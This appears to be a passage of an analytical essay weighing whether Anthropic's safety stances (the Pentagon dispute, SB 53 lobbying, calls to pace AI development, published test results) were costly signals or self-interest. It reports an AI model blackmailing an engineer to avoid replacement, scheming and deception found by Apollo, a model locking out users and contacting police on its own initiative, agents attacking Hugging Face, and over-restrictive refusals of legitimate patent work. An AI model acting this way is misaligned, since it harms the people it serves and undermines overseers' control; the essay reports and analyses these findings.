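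Anthropic lost much of its military business. In June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026), and Hegseth wrote that it had expelled the company "forever".

Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. According to Nolan, the company warned that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protection. Companies include such warnings in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that many customers have done any of these things. Direct legal expenses are probably minor. Even $50 million, a high guess for two cases, would be about 0.15% of revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

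Given what Anthropic knew on February 26, the refusal was a much costlier signal than the promise about ads. Hegseth had already threatened to cut the company off from other agencies and from anyone affiliated with the military. A lab that cared only about revenue could have accepted the department's terms, as OpenAI did in substance, and described existing law as a safeguard.

A more cynical explanation is that Anthropic had spent five years telling customers and staff that it would hold to such limits, and giving way in public would have damaged that reputation too. But if this is why Anthropic held firm, its brand constrained its behaviour when it mattered, which a brand built on empty promises could not have done.

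### Consumers, rival staff and other supporters

Claude had climbed to 7th in the App Store, and its daily downloads had more than tripled, before the dispute reached a crisis. By March 2 it was first. An app usually needs many more downloads to rank near the top of the chart than lower down, so the dispute probably brought in more Americans than the ad did. But rank also depends on how other apps are doing, and it doesn't show how many of the new users stayed or paid.

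Opponents of OpenAI's agreement also urged people to leave ChatGPT. In Ramp's records of business payments, OpenAI's adoption share fell 1.5 percentage points in February, the largest monthly decline Ramp had seen for any AI lab. However, the campaign had almost no time to affect that month's payments, because Altman announced the agreement on February 27.

Protest cancellations would most naturally have come in March, but OpenAI's share barely moved that month, ending at 35.2%. It fell to 32.3% in April. Businesses with renewal dates and approval procedures may have taken a month to leave, though cheaper or better rival products could also have caused the decline. Under its older method, Ramp may also have counted a few customers as lost when they had only changed how they paid.

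Support from rival labs is easier to document. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief for Anthropic in the appeals court, and 38 employees of major AI companies told the California court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers. OpenAI itself told the government that Anthropic should not receive the designation. Such support for a competitor is unusual, but the 38 employees are a tiny fraction of their companies' workforces.

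Other supporters included 149 former judges, former heads of the military services, Catholic theologians and several technology trade associations. The associations reported that their members had lost contracts and feared similar treatment without any prior finding against them. They were defending a supplier's right to negotiate with the government, and a company with no interest in AI safety could have won the same support.

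### Whether the refusal won business customers

Anthropic's adoption share rose from 24.4% in February to 30.6% in March, a record gain in the first full month after the designation. Kharazian wrote for Ramp that businesses had "shrugged it off", meaning that the designation had not scared customers away. Testing the stronger claim that the refusal attracted customers requires an estimate of what Anthropic's March share would have been without the dispute.

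Adoption was already speeding up, and the answer depends heavily on how that trend would have continued:

| Assumption about March without the dispute | Predicted share | Points left for the dispute to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Same gain as January (2.8 points) | 27.2% | 3.4 |
| Same gain as February (4.9 points) | 29.3% | 1.3 |
| Same proportional growth as February (25%) | 30.5% | 0.1 |
| Gain increases by as much as it did in February (to 7.0 points) | 31.4% | −0.8 |

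None of these assumptions is obviously wrong. The dispute may have added more than three points, added nothing, or driven away some customers whom Anthropic's products would otherwise have attracted. February is also an imperfect baseline because the press was already covering the negotiations and the Super Bowl ads ran that month.

Anthropic's gain in March had other causes as well. Businesses that tried the two Claude models released in February may have started paying the following month. The share of businesses paying any AI company also rose by 2.8 percentage points in March, so some of Anthropic's gain came from growth in the whole market.

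Adoption figures do not establish even the weaker claim that businesses were not frightened. The financial technology company that halved its $10 million contract still counts as one paying customer in Ramp's index, and a bank that suspended negotiations was never counted. Adoption share could therefore reach a record even while large buyers cut back as Anthropic's executives described. Many buyers also had little to fear. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* assured them within hours that a designation could legally affect only work on the department's own contracts.

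The dates of individual payments would be better evidence. If the refusal drew customers in, new Claude subscriptions should jump immediately after February 27. If the February models did, the rise should begin earlier and build as businesses finished their trials. Records of whether new customers kept paying OpenAI, as most of Anthropic's existing customers did, would also help. A business that moved on principle would probably cancel ChatGPT, while one that wanted Claude for coding could keep both, so an unusual number of businesses starting Claude and dropping OpenAI within the same few weeks would point to the dispute.

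Measuring the deterrent effect requires a separate comparison between defence contractors and similar companies with no military work. Suppose Claude adoption rose by 4 points among contractors in March and by 7 among the others, after the two groups had grown at the same rate for months. The designation would then have reduced adoption among contractors by about 7 − 4 = 3 points. Researchers still could not tell how many of the other companies' 7 points came from admiration for the refusal, because the new models, which were available to both groups, could also have raised adoption. They would need to know how buyers ranked their reasons before and after the dispute, since a customer who chose Claude for its code in March could easily remember the choice as a matter of principle by the summer.

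## Lobbying for AI regulation and the political backlash

Before the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic had quarrelled with the Trump administration over the company's support for AI regulation. Lobbying for safety rules can help a company by earning it influence with legislators or by burdening its competitors more than itself, but it can also provoke officials who want fewer rules. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, is a good test of whether such rules favour the company, because the law's terms and Anthropic's earlier practices are both public.

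### California's SB 53

Anthropic had been lukewarm about California's previous attempt at regulation, SB 1047, which would have required safety testing for many models that cost more than $100 million to develop. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), the company became more supportive after helping to influence amendments. Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom only that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", and Newsom later vetoed it.

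SB 53 relied on disclosure instead. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill, in September 2025. Newsom signed it that month. The bill's text, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

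| What SB 53 requires of large developers | What Anthropic already did |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Published its Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 |
| Publish a report before releasing a powerful new model | Published system cards |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Had no such duty |
| Give the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models used internally | Had no such duty |
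| Protect whistleblowers | Let staff report breaches of the RSP internally |
| Keep published commitments or pay a penalty | Could revise its policy without penalty |

Anthropic (2025) wrote in its endorsement that California's AI safety bill would "formalize practices" that the company and many other frontier labs already followed. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

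The endorsement was therefore a weak costly signal, because SB 53 required little beyond what Anthropic already did. The company had hesitated over an earlier bill that required more. Late amendments reduced the law's burden further. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, about 0.02% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and took risk assessments of internal models out of public view.

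### Whether the rules burden rivals more

In October 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He said the company was "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation that, in his view, was damaging startups.

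His argument depends on fixed costs. A company needs roughly the same lawyers, testers and paperwork whether it has a hundred customers or a million. If compliance costs every company $5 million a year, the burden looks like this:

| Company | Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A startup | $50 million | 10% |
| A company at SB 53's revenue threshold | $500 million | 1% |
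| Anthropic in 2025 | $4.6 billion | 0.11% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent, in 2024 | $350 billion | 0.001% |

Sacks is right that a uniform rule burdens the smallest companies most, but SB 53 is not uniform, and Anthropic was small compared with Google. A week after the accusation, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

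Amodei overstated the exemption. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law distinguishes frontier developers from large frontier developers, and that only the "large" category depends on revenue. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, whatever its revenue.

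Few startups will have even that duty, because the law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a company that can pay for that much training can afford to write a report. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million.

A better version of the capture argument is that regulation raises costs more for Anthropic's large rivals than for Anthropic. Suppose a full set of safety practices costs $10 million a year and Anthropic already spends $9 million on them. A law requiring them would cost Anthropic another $1 million a year, but would cost a large lab that has done nothing $10 million. Anthropic openly made a similar point when it argued that, without SB 53, competition would tempt labs to cut back their safety programmes. Its advantage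 over OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft was probably small, since they had similar policies, but a lab such as xAI had more to do. This advantage doesn't show bad faith, because any law that spreads a good practice costs least for the companies that already follow it.

Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's responsibility for state regulation. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Anthropic had opposed the ban, but it could hardly have produced that majority. Sacks has interests of his own. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of him, describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments.

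The argument resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts and Sacks repeated his charge. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Amodei's reply to Baker that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". Sacks then wrote that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted long waits for approval and an advantage for China. Kahn sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules, but conceded that chains comply more easily than family businesses. The comparison is weaker for a licensing system, because restaurant inspections don't delay a product for months, and an AI model may be out of date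 by the time it is approved.

Sacks's best evidence came in October 2026. He wrote that a safety bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That is a tenth of SB 53's threshold. On the assumptions above, training a model to the bill's threshold would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can raise. If the price of computing halved every two years, the cost would fall to $3.5 million in four years, so a fixed threshold would cover more small companies each year.

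But Sacks also conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the charge of "regulatory capture" suggests. Congress could raise the threshold over time or add a revenue exemption like California's. If Anthropic resisted both changes, the charge would be much more convincing.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

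By then Anthropic was asking for far more than disclosure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei (2026) called for labs to slow how quickly they make models more capable. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents would attempt. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet, and argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

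Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He also wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He wanted governments to seek an understanding with China while keeping their controls on chip exports.

Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the direction, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Their support weakens the theory that pacing is a scheme to benefit Anthropic, since its three closest American competitors would presumably have recognized such a scheme and opposed it. It fits better with a scheme to benefit all four companies at the expense of everyone else.

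Sacks, who by then had left his White House post but chaired the president's council of science advisers, took that view. He told the labs to slow down on their own if they wanted to, and to stop seeking an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thought product liability and market pressure already disciplined them. He also suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off much of that month's alarm, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

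A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the danger remains. Still, the suggestion that labs slow down voluntarily is a fair test of their sincerity, and Anthropic partly met it that autumn by delaying the training of its next model.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected from the opposite side. Karpf agreed that commercial racing was dangerous and wanted regulation, but opposed letting the industry police itself, especially under the guidance of the company leading the race.

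### The subscribers' lawsuit

Soon after the rivals' leaders publicly supported slowing AI development, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged in the September 18 suit that the leaders' support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

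US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, even if each has a good reason. But the subscribers have to prove an agreement, and executives can express the same opinion in public without having made one. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver, which can be read either way. It suggests he thought some coordination would otherwise be illegal, but also that he was waiting for permission. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

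The suit is a cost that a lab with no public position on safety would not have faced. It is also an obstacle to the "race to the top". A lab may copy a rival's safety practice on its own, but two labs that promise each other to slow down may have to defend the promise in court.

### The November proposals

Amodei returned to the subject on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five elements for federal legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

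1. Labs would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. A lab might, for instance, have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
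5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Sacks again called this regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen quote his objection that these were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the system would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, so this objection too depends on which models Congress decides to cover. But a law gives less protection as it exempts more small developers, which Amodei tends not to address when he answers the capture charge. As VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that users can download and alter until few safeguards remain.

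Two of Amodei's positions are hard to reconcile with regulatory capture. An established company that wanted federal law to protect it would ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to protect companies that comply from lawsuits. Amodei instead says that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also says that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Sacks had complained in September that the labs wanted an approval process in place of product liability, but Amodei was now asking for both.

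The waiting period is harder to judge because its effect on Anthropic depends on which models must wait. Suppose Anthropic's best model is four months ahead of a rival's. If the rule covers only models stronger than any already in use, Anthropic must wait while the rival catches up, and could lose two or three months of its lead, a real sacrifice. If instead every lab must wait after each large advance of its own, the delay is the same for all of them and Anthropic stays four months ahead. That version would slow the race, which is Amodei's stated aim, but it would also tend to preserve the labs' current ranking, which would support Karpf's suspicion.

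### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates), said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and it opposed candidates who favoured strict state regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates from both parties who want AI safeguards.

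Anthropic's gift was less than a sixth of what its opponents had raised, and about 0.4% of its 2025 revenue. It still cost more than endorsing a bill, and it put Anthropic in open conflict with people who could influence the administration. Self-interest explains the gift as well as principle does, since companies often spend money to get favourable laws. Brockman's position was odder, because he had helped to fund the main campaign against AI regulation and then, nine months after Anthropic's donation, joined Altman in calling for limits on superintelligence.

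Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters had sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI". She expected Democrats to regulate it more actively. The result was good for Anthropic's agenda, but $20 million can't have done much to cause it. Opposition parties usually gain seats in midterm elections, and voters had many other grievances. Measuring the money's effect would require comparing similar races with and without it, and even that comparison would mislead if the groups chose candidates who were already likely to win.

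A sympathetic Congress may not be enough to enact AI regulation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require many Republican votes. Parthasarathy thought some Republicans might cooperate because they had seen the consequences of doing nothing.

### What influence Anthropic gained

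Anthropic had access to policymakers. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, testified before a Senate committee in December 2025, and Amodei had discussed US leadership in AI with Trump at a summit in Pennsylvania earlier that year. But any company of its size gets meetings, and Chhabra's written testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), was about competition with China, on which Anthropic and many senators already agreed.

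Adopted provisions are better evidence. Anthropic says it helped propose the revenue exemption in SB 53. The law also requires every large developer to publish the kind of safety framework Anthropic introduced in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic did, and says the frameworks became a foundation for regulation, including California's. A legislature is more likely to require something if a successful company has shown that it can be done, though this sequence doesn't prove influence.

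Embedded evaluators spread faster. Amodei proposed them on September 12. On September 29 the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House that, according to Amodei, advocated similar steps across the industry, and in November OpenAI announced its own embedded assessments. OpenAI had other reasons to want outside scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in. Even so, the clearest sign of influence in this period is that a specific proposal reached a White House document in 17 days, even though the administration was fighting Anthropic in court.

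However, this influence produced promises rather than laws. VandeHei and Allen wrote in early December that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were "no new laws, no real enforcement". Abroad, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, seven other companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The company with the strongest safety brand and the company whose agents had attacked Hugging Face accepted the same terms, so a buyer could learn nothing about either from its signature.

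### What it may have cost

The government's heaviest penalty against Anthropic, the supply-chain risk designation, followed a dispute over military contract terms. Anthropic's lobbying may have made officials more willing to punish the company, but lobbying was not the stated reason.

Anthropic suffered another setback in June 2026, when the government issued an export-control directive concerning its new models. Anthropic said the directive suspended "all access" to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while Kahn calls it a temporary restriction on foreign access to Fable 5. Either way, the government had interfered with the sale of a leading American AI product within weeks of its release. The directive disrupted Anthropic's business through the same kind of power that the company had for years urged Washington to use against China. Anthropic had also given up some revenue by ending sales of its own services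 to Chinese-controlled companies.

The directive was a penalty for Anthropic's politics only if the government would have treated an equally capable model from another lab more leniently. The government may instead have acted because it believed Anthropic's warnings. A company that tells officials its models could help attackers gives them a reason to control who uses those models, and even an administration friendly to Anthropic might have made the same decision. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how the government handled OpenAI's closest equivalent.

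The events of that autumn suggest that supporting regulation was not enough to bring punishment. Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed Amodei's call in September, and none of their companies received a designation like Anthropic's. But they had spoken up later and together, and had not spent three years lobbying. In October, Anthropic warned investors of "disproportionate regulatory action" in its S-1, and Nolan lists possible nationalization among the political risks in the filing.

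According to Kahn, the June restriction helped prompt a British government review of how losing access to American frontier models would affect the country's economy and security. A foreign customer such as a British bank might admire Anthropic's caution but still hesitate to build its systems on a model that Washington could cut off, though it would have the same concern about OpenAI's models.

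## Publishing alarming findings: the blackmail test and Claude Mythos

Anthropic's case for regulation depends on people believing that AI is dangerous, and some of its best-known evidence of that danger comes from tests of its own models. A warning about a product should put customers off, but they also learn from it that the product is powerful.

OpenAI faced this suspicion first. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model it considered too dangerous to release in full, and published it in stages over the rest of the year. Critics called the warning a publicity stunt, and the complete model came out that November without any obvious harm. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a software engineer's blog post, links the episode to Anthropic through two of its co-founders. Dario Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's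 policy director, argued publicly for withholding it. The blogger declines to call such warnings marketing, because a timeline can't show intent. GPT-2's uneventful release can't show it either, since the result would look the same whether the precaution had worked or had never been needed.

### The blackmail test

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. In one group of tests, researchers told the model it was an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and sharing its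 values, and more often when the replacement had different values. Earlier Claude models had also attempted blackmail, but less often.

The 84% figure is weak evidence of how Opus 4 would behave in an office, because the researchers built the scenario to produce extreme behaviour. When Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The researchers therefore left it only two choices, blackmail or accepting its replacement.

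Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, made an arguably more serious finding. An early version of Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against using that version even inside Anthropic. Anthropic blamed this mostly on the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions, which it said it had since largely fixed. But it had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model, and inferred from its own similar tests that the problem had shrunk.

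Journalists focused on the blackmail. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that the emails were fictional and that the model had tried "less drastic efforts" first, but omitted that the researchers had ruled out every alternative. Fortune (2025) wrote that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced." PC Gamer put the 84% in its headline and explained in the article that the number needed context. In *System Card*, the developer Simon Willison called the findings "proper science fiction" and recommended the document as entertainment.

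Businesses had more reason to worry about a less famous result. When researchers showed Opus 4 serious wrongdoing by its users, let it run commands and told it to "take initiative", it frequently locked the users out of systems or sent evidence to journalists and the police. A company is unlikely to recreate the blackmail scenario by accident, but it may well tell an AI agent to take initiative, and the agent may misread what it finds in the company's files.

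Anthropic's sales show no sign of damage. The table combines figures that Reuters obtained from unnamed sources and The Star published in *Exclusive-Anthropic hits $3 billion in annualized revenue on business demand for AI* (2025) with later figures from Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026). Annualised revenue is current sales projected over a year.

| Date | Annualised revenue | Approximate monthly growth since the previous date |
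|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Nearly $1 billion | |
| End of March 2025 | $2 billion | 26% |
| End of May 2025 | $3 billion | 22% |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 17% |
| Early March 2026 | $19 billion | 45% |
| Early April 2026 | More than $30 billion | 58% |

Almost all the growth up to the end of May 2025 came before the system card. Revenue tripled over the next seven months. The monthly growth rate fell, but it had already been falling, as usually happens when a company gets larger. These figures are consistent with customers ignoring the blackmail finding, but also with the finding driving away a few customers while the new model's coding ability attracted many more. Menlo found that customers adopted Claude 4 Sonnet quickly, but this doesn't show that they accepted the blackmailing model, because Anthropic had reported that Sonnet, a cheaper model released the same day, behaved considerably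 better.

It is also unclear whether the system card made rivals more open. Fortune noted that Google and OpenAI were facing criticism at the time for publishing safety reports late or not at all. In June 2025 Anthropic ran a similar blackmail test on 16 models and found that leading models from OpenAI, Google and xAI also resorted to blackmail in most runs. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models that August. But xAI launched Grok 4 in July without a system card, two months after Anthropic published its 120-page card.

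A rival could also have drawn the opposite lesson. Anthropic got headlines about blackmail because it looked hard for bad behaviour and published what it found, while a lab that hadn't run the test had nothing to report. If buyers had punished Anthropic for those headlines, labs across the industry would have had a reason to avoid such testing. Anthropic's revenue, at least, gave rivals no reason to think that publishing alarming findings would ruin them.

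### Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of fear-based marketing

Eleven months later Anthropic announced a model that it would not sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, said that Claude Mythos Preview could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to launch partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These partners and organisations were to use the model to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

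Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared Anthropic to a company that says it has built a bomb and was about to drop it on its listeners, then adds, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million." He also said that some people in the industry used safety to justify keeping AI in the hands of a small group, and that OpenAI would lean towards wider release.

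The joke had the payment backwards, because Anthropic was giving the $100 million away. But free use can be a sales technique, and Anthropic planned to charge participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out. Altman was also a competitor, and his own company had made GPT-2 famous by withholding it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that by June OpenAI was also giving unrestricted access to its hacking-capable models only to vetted researchers and partners.

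In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who didn't share Altman's commercial interest, quoted a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped". The sceptic accepted some of the results but complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that Anthropic hadn't made clear how much humans had helped. Withholding a model makes claims about it harder to check, whatever the reason, so outside tests were the best way to examine the charge of hype.

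### What outside testers found

The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview soon after the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

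Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

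In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the claims with the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It treated exploiting a known flaw and finding an unknown one as separate skills, and combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

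Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests, and that GPT-5.5's public release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Other comparisons used tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's free credits had paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security startup AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of Anthropic's showcase examples. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already examined, received five reports from Mythos Preview,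 one of which identified a real flaw of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems better than earlier tools had.

Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered. That still saves human reviewers a great deal of time. Overall, it concluded that the model's hacking abilities were not just "hype", and that releasing them widely would probably force companies to repair flaws much faster.

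The outside evidence thus supports Anthropic's warning better than its publicity, which emphasized the thousands of flaws the model had found. Its advantage over earlier models is hardest to establish in finding flaws. There is better evidence for the jump in its ability to exploit them, which is also the stronger reason for caution, because an attacker who can't exploit a flaw gains little from knowing about it.

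### What Anthropic gained and gave up

Mythos Preview can't explain Anthropic's rapid growth that spring. Annualised revenue passed $30 billion around the time of the announcement, so the businesses providing that revenue had signed up before they heard of the model. More than 1,000 of them were each spending over $1 million a year.

The new relationships are easier to connect to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries would join the roughly 50 initial partners, many of them in industries such as power, water and health care. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The announcement also promoted Claude Security to everyone outside the project. This product scans software with Anthropic's publicly available models.

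If the initial partners shared the $100 million in credits equally, each would have received about $2 million of free use, twice what it took to rank among Anthropic's thousand largest customers. The credits cost Anthropic less than their list price, and the trial introduced its product to security departments that might otherwise have taken months to approve it. At least one participant, the financial technology company FIS, later said it was extending its work under Project Glasswing by adopting Anthropic's new data safeguards. But many of the most prominent partners already had close ties to Anthropic. Amazon and Google, for example, were investors and sold Claude through their cloud services.

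Anthropic also lost revenue by not selling the model, which counts against these gains. It released a version to the public on June 9, after 63 days. Its revenue averaged about $127 million a day that quarter, or about $8 billion over the 63 days. If general access would have raised revenue by 5% to 20%, withholding the model cost between $400 million and $1.6 billion, far more than the credits.

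The true cost may have been much lower, because Anthropic was already short of computing capacity. If every chip was in use, serving Mythos Preview would have meant serving less of something else. Willison (2026) noted in July that Anthropic had originally given limited capacity as its reason for restricting the public version on subscription plans. A cynic could therefore argue that Anthropic lacked the capacity to offer the model widely in April and presented that shortage as restraint.

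Withholding Mythos also used up part of Anthropic's lead. By July 12, Willison considered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol clearly in the same class. By that judgement, the lead lasted about three months, and most customers could not use Mythos for the first two. According to the law firm Steptoe, Mowshowitz disagreed and rated Sol as still short of Mythos. Even so, a company that cared only about revenue and had spare capacity would have had a strong reason to sell Mythos while it had no equal.

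### Claude Fable 5 and the retention rule

The public version, Claude Fable 5, used the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5. When a user asked for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, an automatic system passed the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" at first, so the system would also divert some legitimate work.

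On June 2 Anthropic wrote that releasing such a model would need highly robust safeguards that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had yet built. It released Fable 5 a week later, and the timing invites suspicion. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards that week, or it may have decided that a cruder system that blocked too much was good enough to start with. FAR.AI's July tests found no easy general way round Fable 5's defences, which supports the second explanation. But people who took the June 2 statement literally could reasonably wonder how long Anthropic's warnings were meant to apply.

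Customers complained about the caution. A lawyer at Steptoe found that Fable 5 balked at ordinary patent questions because the patents covered pharmaceutical products. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

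Kharazian of Ramp judged in August that Fable 5 had disappointed, both in how many businesses adopted it and in how they used it. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, reports that Kharazian blamed the price and regulators' data-retention requirements. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, attributed the problem to "strict legal requirements".

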